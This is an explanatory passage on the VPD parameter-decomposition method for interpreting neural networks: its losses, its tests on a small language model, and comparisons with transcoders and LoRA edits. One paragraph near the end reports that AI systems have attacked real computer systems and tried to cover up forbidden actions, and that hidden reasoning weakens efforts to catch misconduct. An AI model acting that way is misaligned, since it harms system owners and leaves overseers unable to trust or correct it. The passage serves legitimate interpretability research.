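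Random masks probably fail to prepare a decomposition for the removal of nearly all unimportant weights because they almost never remove that many. The average of 1,000 random sources nearly always lies between 0.47 and 0.53, so training mostly tests networks that retain about half of their unimportant weights.

The weakness of random ablation therefore appears when most of the unimportant weights are removed at once, as well as in obscure combinations that only an optimiser would find. Removing most of them at once is close to the lenient test that earlier methods used. The comparison covers only two runs on one model, but the runs differ only in the adversarial loss, so the improvement very likely comes from that loss.

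Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD can easily achieve almost perfect reconstruction on the lenient test, which uses the importances themselves as masks, if that test is part of the training loss. They don't consider this evidence that the decomposition captures more of the network's computation, because a decomposition can pass this test in ways that would fail with other masks.

### How much robustness to ask for

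If neither random ablation nor complete robustness is the right standard, the required level of robustness must lie in between. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying way to set it, but they suggest asking which ablations people will realistically perform when they study or edit a model, and on which inputs. A decomposition is robust enough if those ablations are unlikely to cause unexpected changes on those inputs.

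The paper's example is an attempt to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology. An editor could ablate subcomponents that the model needs only for biological texts, and would want its behaviour on other texts to stay the same. The subcomponents an editor chooses are very unlikely to match the pattern of interference on some unrelated input. Even if they did, the edited model would go wrong on that input and few others. A systematic defect is more serious, because an ordinary edit might then disrupt many unrelated texts.

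On this view, the unused circuits in the superposition example do play a small part in the computation, so a description that omits them is not completely faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues usually accept this because the description is much shorter and still predicts the model's behaviour in almost every case of interest.

This answer leaves open how long a search a decomposition should withstand. It also depends on knowing the intended uses. One particularly demanding use is merging explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network. Each merger restores subcomponents that were unimportant on some of the inputs, so an account that covers thousands of inputs has to tolerate thousands of restored subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness this requires, or whether their decomposition has enough.

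They also consider their search method fairly primitive. They suggest, for example, concentrating on particular combinations of masks, such as those that restore the subcomponents needed on other inputs in the same batch. This would test the combinations that matter for merging explanations more directly than a general search for damage would.

### The residual component

In APD and SPD, the pieces add up only approximately to the original weights. VPD makes the sum exact by defining one more piece for every matrix, the residual component:

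*Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)*

This definition alone would make any set of subcomponents satisfy parameter faithfulness. VPD therefore always gives Δ an importance of 0 and its own sources, so both random and adversarial masks can remove any fraction of it. If Δ contained anything the output depended on, the reconstruction losses would rise.

Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have a rank above one, so it could hide complicated computations. Because the reconstruction losses never reach zero, Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise Δ's size directly, measured as the average of its squared entries over all the decomposed matrices. This is the same as SPD's faithfulness loss. VPD also minimises this penalty alone for 400 steps before the main training.

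At the end of training, the average squared entry was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015 in size. Because the penalty has a very large weight, it still made up about 24 of the total loss of 24.6. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the exact weight matters little. They recommend increasing it tenfold at a time until the subcomponents alone reproduce the original model's output almost perfectly.

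Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) later expanded the residual component's role in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, using it to hold every mechanism not needed for a chosen set of inputs.

### A penalty on frequent use

A rank-one subcomponent is not always simple. In the first section's matrix with two identical columns, (3, 1), a single subcomponent can serve two unrelated inputs. The importance loss does not favor splitting it into one subcomponent per column. If the two inputs never occur together, the network needs only one subcomponent at a time either way.

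Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network design, ping-pong superposition, in which this problem is much larger. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share origin or target neurons, so each group also sums to a rank-one matrix. With the importance loss alone, a decomposition could stop at eight subcomponents instead of finding all 64.

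They saw signs of the same fault in some decompositions of real models. Certain subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their dot product with the input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

The frequency loss favours splitting such subcomponents. For each one, let s be the sum of its importances over all the token positions in a batch, each raised to the power p. If the importances are all 0 or 1, s is simply the number of positions where the network needs the subcomponent. The loss, apart from division by the number of positions, is

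*Σ over all subcomponents of s × log₂(1 + s)*

Suppose a matrix does some work at eight positions in a batch. Different ways of dividing it have these costs:

| Division | Importance loss | Frequency loss |
|---|---|---|
| One piece, needed at 8 positions | 8 | 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 |
| Two pieces, needed at 4 different positions each | 8 | 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 |
| Eight pieces, needed at 1 different position each | 8 | 8 × log₂ 2 = 8 |
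| Two pieces, both needed at all 8 positions | 16 | 2 × 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 50.7 |

The importance loss is the same for the first three divisions, but the frequency loss is lower for the finer ones. If the columns of the (3, 1) matrix are each used at four positions, separating them reduces the frequency loss from 25.4 to 18.6.

The last row shows why the penalty does not break everything into fragments. As with SPD's importance loss, cutting a necessary subcomponent in half doubles its penalty. A split is worthwhile only if the network can do without each part at some of the positions, and the reconstruction losses determine whether it can. Without those losses, the penalty would favor the lookup table.

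The incentive to split subcomponents is mild in practice. A training batch has 32,768 positions, and the frequency loss has half the weight of the importance loss. For a subcomponent needed at 10% of the positions, the two losses add up to 1 + ½ × log₂(3,278), or about 6.8, per use. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each needed at half of those positions, lowers this to about 6.3. This reduction is probably too small to favor a split that noticeably harms reconstruction.

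### Why a logarithm

Many other formulas would also penalise frequent use more than proportionally. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this one mainly by experiment, but they also offer an argument from the number of bits needed to describe each subcomponent:

1. A computer stores a subcomponent's weights with limited precision. Using b bits leaves an error δ whose size is roughly proportional to 2⁻ᵇ.
2. The error affects the output only where the subcomponent is important. At each of those positions, it increases the KL divergence by an amount roughly proportional to δⁿ, for some whole number n.
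3. Over s positions, the total increase is proportional to s × δⁿ.
4. To keep that total below a fixed limit, b has to grow in proportion to log₂(s)/n.

Suppose n is 2 and a subcomponent is needed at 64 positions instead of 4. The tolerable damage per position is then 16 times smaller, so δ must be four times smaller, which takes two more bits. Counting a subcomponent's bits every time it appears in the description of an input gives a total that contains a term proportional to s × log₂(s). The extra 1 in VPD's formula is for numerical stability.

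The argument assumes that an error in any subcomponent does about the same amount of harm at every position where that subcomponent is important. The argument makes the logarithm a reasonable choice, but does not show that frequency is the right measure of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that their choice is optimal, but report that it works well enough. They also report that too low a weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions.

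In an online discussion of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues, a reader asked whether VPD depends on every subcomponent being useful on only a few tokens. The reader suspected that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, might be active much more often. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find subcomponents that matter on almost every token, such as two that together make a model attend to the previous token. He expected difficulty if many circuits in the same layer were all in use on every token. If the circuits were not always active together, separating them would lower the loss in theory, but he did not know whether training would separate them in practice.

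### Predicting importance from the whole network

Each of SPD's importance predictors received a single dot product as input. VPD replaces them with one transformer that predicts the importance of every subcomponent at once. For each token, the transformer rescales the activations that enter all 24 matrices and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers. It passes this list through eight layers and outputs 38,912 importances. Each prediction can therefore take into account activations elsewhere in the network.

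Its attention also works in both directions, so the importance of a subcomponent at one token can depend on later tokens. This is useful because some subcomponents prepare information for attention to carry to later tokens, and they may be unimportant if no later token uses it.

Based on its published dimensions, the predictor has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the entire language model it helps to decompose. SPD's random masks limited how much of the target model's computation a powerful predictor could take over. VPD strengthens this protection by using an optimiser to search for the worst permitted masks, but the protection depends on how well that search works.

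VPD also corrects a technical fault in SPD. If importances are clipped to between 0 and 1, a predictor whose output is below 0 gets no gradient to raise it. SPD avoided this by letting importances become slightly negative, but that could make the masks negative too. VPD uses exactly 0 in the forward pass but still passes back a small part of the gradient when doing so would increase the importance.

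With a high weight on the importance loss, SPD had earlier split the output matrix of the 100-function network into about 100 pieces instead of 50. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this split largely disappears with the new clipping. The negative masks therefore caused most of the split, which strengthens the case for 50 pieces.

### An exponent that changes during training

Both the importance loss and the frequency loss raise importances to the power p. SPD trained most easily with p = 2, but a lower p comes closer to counting the subcomponents the network needs. VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training.

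| Importance | Cost at the start (p = 2) | Cost halfway (p = 1.2) | Cost at the end (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.16 |

At first, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.1 is barely penalized, so training can try out many subcomponents on each input. By the end, it is penalized 40% as much as a fully important one, which strongly favors removing it altogether. The average number of subcomponents used per token therefore starts high and falls during training.

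A lower exponent p also reduces the tendency, seen in SPD, for necessary subcomponents to have importances slightly below 1. Near an importance of 1, the pull towards lower values is proportional to p, so it is five times weaker at the end of training than at the start.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that the resulting importances are largely all-or-nothing, whereas real effects come in degrees. They suggest instead training a predictor to output the accuracy level at which each subcomponent begins to matter. The same decomposition could then provide a short, rough description of a computation or a long, exact one.

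### Tuning and larger models

VPD still requires a lot of tuning. Researchers usually have to adjust the weight of the importance loss and the learning rates of both the decomposition and the adversarial search for each new model. Reconstruction collapses if the importance weight is too high, and the network needs too many subcomponents at once if it is too low. The number of subcomponents matters less. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with too many, because a sharp gap in average importance usually separates the subcomponents in use from the rest. They then recommend keeping the number within about twice what the network needs.

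*Weights Read and Write Features* questions whether VPD's training signal works in deeper models. VPD evaluates subcomponents mostly by their effect on the final output, so the signal for an early matrix passes back through all the later layers. The paper proposes an alternative method, ASPD, which trains subcomponents to reproduce their own matrix's output and ties each one to a feature of the activations.

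*Weights Read and Write Features* compared the methods on single matrices from three language models. In one test, a language model was given four texts on which a piece was active and one text from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD's pieces and 20% for VPD's, which is no better than guessing. Adding a loss for the matrix's own output improved VPD's pieces, but they remained worse than ASPD's. Adding VPD's ablation and parameter losses to ASPD had mixed or negative effects.

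This raises doubts about how well VPD will work in larger models, but it doesn't settle which method is more faithful. The odd-one-out test measures whether a piece is active on similar texts, not whether the network works without it on other texts. VPD may also have been at a disadvantage because it needs tuning on each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues have argued since APD that matching internal activations exactly would also reproduce the interference from unused circuits.

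### Grouping subcomponents

SPD left researchers to group subcomponents into mechanisms themselves, while VPD adds a grouping procedure that runs after training. The procedure treats a subcomponent as needed wherever its importance exceeds 0.01, and a group as needed wherever at least one of its members is needed.

The procedure looks for the grouping with the shortest description, using almost the same formula as APD. If there are k groups, the cost is

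*Σ over groups of s × (log₂ k + α × rank)*

where s is the number of positions at which the network needs the group, the rank is the number of subcomponents in it, and α is the cost of describing each one.

As in APD, merging two groups is worthwhile when the network needs them together often enough. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, α = 10, and the network needs each of two single subcomponents at 100 positions. The two should merge if they share more than 60 of those positions.

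The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. Always choosing the merger that gives the shortest description could lead to a poor result later, so it chooses at random, with the odds weighted heavily toward the best few. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further mergers stopped shortening the description.

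The result depends on α, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not explore its values carefully. They found most subcomponents interpretable on their own and rarely used the groups. The procedure also compares importances only at the same token position, although attention often combines computations from different positions. An induction head, for example, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token to predict what comes next. One subcomponent may prepare the search at the current token while another marks the earlier token as a match. If the two are never important at the same position, the procedure has no basis for grouping them, however closely they work together.

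## A full decomposition of a small language model

The main test of VPD was on a small language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues had trained it on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text and code. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey still described it as the largest model decomposed using the full range of its training data.

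About 39 million of the parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors and back, which VPD did not decompose. The other 28 million are in 24 matrices, six per layer. Four belong to the attention block (query, key, value and output) and two to the MLP block (one leading into its neurons and one leading out).

### How many pieces the model needs

VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were in use, meaning that each had an average causal importance above one millionth over the data. At a typical token position, the model needed about 205 of these, or 2.1%.

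| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per token position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An attention subcomponent consists of 1,536 numbers and an MLP subcomponent of 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents together therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so they may not be a shorter description of the whole network than its 28 million weights. The description is shorter for an individual token, because the 205 subcomponents needed contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers.

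Some matrices use very few subcomponents. The query matrix in the second layer is 768 by 768, but only 15 of its subcomponents are in use. Each has rank one, so their sum has rank at most 15. If the query matrix has a higher rank, the rest of it must be in the residual component or in subcomponents that VPD classified as almost never necessary. The ablation tests check whether the model can do without that remainder.

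### How well the pieces predict text

Bushnaq and colleagues measured prediction error by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The target model's loss was 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the actual next token.

Small differences in this loss are hard to judge, so they also converted each loss into a share of the target model's training compute. A model that recovers 10% of the compute predicts text as well as the target model did after 10% of its training. All the masked versions below leave out the residual component.

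| What remains of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

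The version with all subcomponents tests only parameter faithfulness. Its loss is only slightly higher than the target model's, so the residual component contains little that matters for prediction. Even this small increase is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute, because late training reduces loss only slightly.

Random weakening tests mechanistic faithfulness on average. But random masks typically leave about half of each unimportant subcomponent in place, so a loss of 2.84 doesn't show that the model can work without those subcomponents.

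The fourth row most directly tests the claim that 205 subcomponents per token are enough. With everything else removed, the loss rises by 0.23, and the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. The sparse description therefore covers much of what the model can do but omits most of the gains from the later part of training. The fifth row is nearly identical, which shows that subcomponents with importance below 0.1 contribute very little.

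Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other method with a reported figure for recovered compute. It was a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8% to 27% while replacing all 24 matrices. The comparison is loose because the two target models differ greatly in size and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

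The results are much less favourable in the worst case. To evaluate it, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks on 128 sequences of 512 tokens and measured the KL divergence from the target model's predictions.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps the damage is moderate, and text generated under such masks isn't complete nonsense. After 320 steps the model's predictions are useless. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. A divergence of 40.2 means that the masked model assigns almost no probability to the tokens that are likely under the target model, even though the optimiser ablated only subcomponents that VPD had classified as unimportant.

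The decomposition therefore fails the strict form of mechanistic faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, but they too think this decomposition should be more robust, and they suspect much better results are possible.

### An attention behaviour in several heads

Many attention subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one key subcomponent responds to the word "it", another to newlines and the ends of texts, and a value subcomponent to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Each query or key subcomponent writes to all six heads of its layer, so it can take part in several heads.

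The clearest example is attention to the previous token, which many language models need in order to recognise words and phrases that span several tokens. In this model, one head in the second layer does this most strongly, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the same layer also give recent tokens a good deal of attention, though a researcher who treats heads as units would call only the strongest one the previous-token head.

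To find the cause, Bushnaq and colleagues split up the attention score, the number that determines how much one token attends to an earlier one. In each head, the score is a sum over all pairs of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent:

*score = Σ over pairs of (v_q · x) × (u_q · R u_k) × (v_k · y)*

Here x contains the activations at the current token and y those at the earlier token. The first factor measures how strongly the query subcomponent responds to the current token, and the last measures how strongly the key subcomponent responds to the earlier token. The middle factor depends on the weights and on the distance between the tokens, because R is a rotation whose angle grows with that distance.

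Suppose the outer factors are 2 and 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 for adjacent tokens but −0.1 for tokens 20 positions apart. The pair then adds 3 to the previous token's score and subtracts 0.6 from the score of the token 20 positions away.

With 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, the second layer has 720 query-key pairs. One pair shows the pattern expected of previous-token attention, with a strong positive middle factor at short distances and a weak or negative one further away. Its query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%. Their weights are largest in the head with the strongest previous-token attention, but are also substantial in other heads.

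Large weights in several heads are only weak evidence of a shared computation, so Bushnaq and colleagues also ablated the query subcomponents. Removing the query subcomponent of this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise had it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. This attention also disappeared across heads when they subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores.

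The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, newlines and similar tokens. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. So one head contributes to several behaviours, each of which is spread over several heads.

It is less clear why the model divides the work this way. Each head can read at most 128 of the 768 dimensions in the running total, and the heads involved in previous-token attention seem to read largely different ones, so using several heads may let the model copy more information from the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this evidence as weak, because the overlaps between heads were close to those between random matrices.

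Some subcomponents have a narrower reach. One query subcomponent that responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs lies mainly in a single head, with a smaller part in a second. It responds strongly to "is" in most sentences, but VPD usually assigns it high importance only where a word such as "there" or "it" comes earlier, as in "there is". Without a matching key subcomponent at an earlier token, its response barely affects attention. Here VPD's importance predictor benefits from information about the rest of the network, which SPD's small predictors lacked.

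### Transcoders on the same model

The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, which imitate an MLP block with a much wider layer in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds on the same model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. Neither kind decomposes attention, so the comparison covers only the MLP blocks.

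They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active pieces. A transcoder feature and a subcomponent aren't equivalent units, so they counted in three ways:

- active pieces per transcoder or weight matrix;
- active pieces involved in producing one MLP block's output, which allows for VPD's use of two matrices per block;
- the total number of parameters in the active pieces.

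VPD had a lower loss than the transcoders at a given sparsity on all three counts. However, VPD had an advantage because it was trained to match the final output, which the test also measured, while the transcoders were trained to match each block's activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to match the final output by KL divergence, and VPD's lead disappeared. This time they replaced the four blocks in two ways. In the first, each transcoder receives the activations the original model would have produced at that point. In the second, it receives the modified model's activations, including any errors from earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

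| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's figures are higher than the 0.23 in the earlier table, even though the earlier test masked the attention matrices as well. They are therefore best compared only with the transcoders' figures here.

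Each kind of transcoder did well under the conditions it was trained in and badly under the others. Cross-layer transcoders had the same problem. A transcoder that had learned only what its MLP block computes should work about equally well in both tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on activations containing errors from earlier transcoders had also learned to compensate for those errors. This helps the combined replacement predict text, but it makes each transcoder a less accurate account of its own block.

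Transcoders trained one at a time, with the rest of the model intact, were the most robust. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when used alone and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

VPD had the same range of 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. One reason is that its pieces come from the original weights and use the original neurons. Another is that its training masks random sets of matrices by random amounts, which covers conditions similar to all of the tests. Each transcoder was trained under only one set of conditions. A transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions would be a fairer comparison and might be much less fragile.

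Bushnaq and colleagues compared how interpretable the pieces are using the same kind of odd-one-out test as *Weights Read and Write Features*. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on each block's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Without that cut-off, the subcomponents scored much lower.

The cut-off is reasonable, since subcomponents with an importance below 0.1 hardly affect the loss. But the result doesn't favour VPD over ordinary transcoders, and it may not carry over to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* found poor scores for VPD on one. Labels written by a language model can also miss patterns. For example, two query subcomponents tend to respond to the tokens after the first one in a text, but their labels don't mention this.

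### More room, the same number of pieces

When a method splits features, the number of pieces it finds depends more on its capacity than on the network. To test whether VPD does this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents, or from about 19,000 to 156,000. Every run ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. The 9,972 given above is based on a different threshold, so it isn't comparable. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, which means that VPD left the extra subcomponents unused because using them would not have improved either measure. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion to capacity.

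They had seen the same pattern in every other network they decomposed with SPD or VPD. The pattern fits their argument that ablating many combinations of pieces exposes pieces that are needlessly narrow.

A second test compared the directions that pieces write to in small and large decompositions. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57.0% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000, which suggests that the larger transcoder had split them. The figure was only 2.7% for VPD's smallest and largest runs.

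This second result is weaker than it looks, because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the most similar directions in two VPD runs have an average similarity of only about 0.5. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match, let alone two. The constant number of pieces is better evidence against splitting.

That constant number is still not a property of the network alone, because it also depends on how strongly the researcher penalises frequent use.

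### Agreement between runs

Training starts from random subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with a different random seed to check whether the same pieces appeared. For each piece in the first run, they found the most similar piece in the second, then averaged these similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every piece in the first run had an exact counterpart in the second.

| Pieces compared | Average best similarity |
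|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, grouped subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, either direction | 0.13 |

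VPD's scores are well above those of random directions, but a similarity of 0.5 is still an angle of 60 degrees. Whole subcomponents are even less similar, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarity between their read directions and the similarity between their write directions.

VPD's runs mostly disagree about a network's mechanisms, so either the network has no single true set of mechanisms or VPD doesn't find it. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They point out that training a network is easy partly because many different settings of its weights work well, and they suspect that one network may likewise have many faithful decompositions.

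The training objective explains part of the difference. Transcoders trained on the final output agreed less than VPD, although the same kinds of transcoder did much better when trained on activations. Matching every activation constrains a method more than matching only the output. VPD deliberately leaves activations unconstrained so that it doesn't have to reproduce interference.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of directions within a larger mechanism. SPD could split a two-dimensional identity matrix into two pieces in many different ways, all with the same sum. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that individual features in sparse autoencoders often failed to reappear with a new seed, but the unstable ones were concentrated in low-dimensional spaces that did reappear.

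If this were the main reason in VPD's case, grouping subcomponents should raise the agreement considerably, but it rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping procedure was largely untuned, so this result doesn't rule the explanation out, but there is no direct evidence for it yet. Results were better in a narrower test, where Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model for just two prompts and 69 of the 77 subcomponents closely matched ones they found for either prompt alone.

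High agreement would not prove a decomposition right either. A singular value decomposition gives essentially the same answer every time, but it finds only two pieces in the three-input network from the first section, whose natural description has three.

Disagreement between runs counts against the claim that VPD has found *the* mechanisms of this model, and it makes a statement such as "the model has 9,972 pieces" hard to interpret. It counts much less against the results of particular ablations. Removing one query subcomponent stopped several heads from attending to recent tokens, and this is true whether or not another run would have found the same subcomponent.

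### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent has a known role, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after the first character. Replacing the prediction after every colon would not work, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

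In the third layer's MLP output matrix, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of emoticons and have little or no response elsewhere. They picked one and changed what it writes, leaving what it reads alone:

*new matrix = W − (u + α × e) vᵀ*

This formula replaces the old subcomponent, uvᵀ, with one that writes −α × e, where e is the direction that raises the probability of "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is necessary because the subcomponent's dot product with emoticons is negative. With α = 3, the new subcomponent adds 6 × e when the dot product is −2 and nothing when it is 0.

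The edit worked, but it also had some effect on other text. To judge these side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained the LoRAs to predict "o" at the right tokens and to leave predictions for the 20 tokens on either side unchanged.

With ten training examples, LoRA did less damage than the hand edit to the surrounding text but more to text in general. With 947 examples, it did less damage than the hand edit to both. Bushnaq and colleagues call their result very preliminary and acknowledge they chose the task because the model had suitable subcomponents for it.

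LoRA had one advantage in this comparison because VPD had already found its training examples, which were the places where VPD judged the emoticon subcomponent important. A hand edit may be more useful when researchers lack good training examples or want to know exactly what they are changing.

One of the researchers later tried a more restricted edit on the same decomposition, to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents. It often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well because, according to their labels, most of the 16 responded to foreign text in general. The researcher then kept only one subcomponent, whose label mentioned only German, and trained a single multiplier for it.

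Training that number on only about four German tokens reduced German predictions to the level of guessing, with little harm to English, whereas LoRA needed 32 tokens. The single-number edit also left French and Spanish almost intact, although it was not trained to do so. It damaged Italian, apparently because the subcomponent was less specific to German than its label suggested.

The researcher admitted that the four-token figure does not count all the German text already used for the decomposition and the labels. The experiment also did not include a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, which might also have found a direction for German. Still, the labels helped to diagnose and fix a side effect, and the LoRAs offered no way to do this.

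### Further tests and rival priorities

Others can test the decomposition because it has been released. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment by Mayner hosted by Goodfire, examined the step that groups subcomponents into mechanisms. VPD groups subcomponents that the network needs at the same time. Mayner expected that grouping subcomponents whose gradients have similar effects on the output would work better, and specified the test in advance.

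The prediction was wrong. On 20 published decompositions of small networks, grouping by simultaneous need scored 0.99 for matching the expected mechanisms, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The gradient method that Mayner had favoured scored −0.01.

For the 67-million-parameter model, where the right groups are unknown, he divided the subcomponents into 1,024 groups and tested how they affected predictions. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which should continue with "her". Removing the groups selected by simultaneous need reduced the probability of "her" by a factor of about 1.5 million, while removing those from one gradient-based method reduced it by a factor of only about five. With the rest of the model ablated, restoring the groups selected by simultaneous need recovered 99.9% of the lost log probability, while restoring those from the gradient-based method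 recovered none.

These results support VPD's basis for grouping, but the groups of subcomponents needed at the same time also did more damage to unrelated predictions. Some of these groups may contain subcomponents needed for almost every prediction, which would make the groups look essential to any behaviour. Mayner's test compares ways of grouping the same subcomponents, so it can't show whether the subcomponents themselves are right.

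Cammarata makes the more basic objection that researchers should study a network's own neurons before training something else to explain them. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function if one considers their positive and negative activations separately, and that roughly another 7% have two related functions. He argues that researchers working on decomposition methods pursue increasingly elaborate reconstruction goals and usually ignore the original network.

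The second part of this criticism fits transcoders better than VPD, whose pieces add up to the original weights. But the first part points to a missing comparison, because Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders but not with the model's MLP neurons under the same ablations. The 67-million-parameter model has 12,288 of these neurons, more than the number of subcomponents VPD uses in the entire network. The case for VPD is stronger for attention, where Cammarata's findings about neurons don't apply and the obvious units, the heads, each take part in several behaviours.

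The compute required is another obstacle. When VPD's developers released it, they thought the approach was more or less ready for models that people care about. A few months later, Vigouroux and one of those developers, Sharkey, wrote that scaling parameter decomposition needs vast compute and is "costly and risky". They proposed decomposing only the parts of a model used for chosen inputs.

Others have given full decomposition a lower priority. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work likely to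 help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may become a less reliable way to catch misconduct. Lindsey's team therefore wants tools that inspect a model's activations directly, and these can be useful without a complete account of the weights.

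The results for the small model partly support this choice. Even for a model with 67 million parameters, the sparse decomposition recovers only about an eighth of the training compute, breaks down under a determined search and changes considerably from one run to the next. The goal may still be reachable, since VPD was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model and its developers expect to improve it. But a team that needs to investigate a frontier model's behaviour within the next 18 months can't yet rely on a full decomposition.

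## Two circuits for the same prediction

Reproducing the small language model's predictions for every possible next token takes about 205 subcomponents at each token position. To find out how the model predicts one particular word, Bushnaq and colleagues narrowed that set further, and the result depended heavily on how they tested the removals. Their main example is the prompt "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To do so, it has to represent both that a possessive pronoun is likely and that "princess" refers to a woman.

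### Selecting pieces for one word

VPD's importance predictor first assigns every subcomponent an importance at each position in the prompt. Those with an importance above 0, typically several hundred, become candidates. Bushnaq and colleagues then set the predictor aside and treat each candidate's importance as a free number, starting from the predicted value. The subcomponents themselves stay fixed. Over 2,000 steps, gradient descent adjusts the importances to minimise

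*−log(probability of "her" after "lost") + λ × importance penalty*

Errors on other words no longer count, so the importances of pieces that serve only those words fall to 0.

The probability comes from a masked network, and the masks can be set in three ways. The importances can serve directly as masks, which completely removes every subcomponent with an importance of 0. The masks can also be random, as in SPD, or half of the loss can come from random masks and half from adversarial ones. The adversarial search takes four updates and sets masks only for the candidates. In ordinary VPD training, the search has to use similar masks on many texts, which stops it from exploiting interference. This constraint doesn't apply with a single prompt, so the other subcomponents get random masks.

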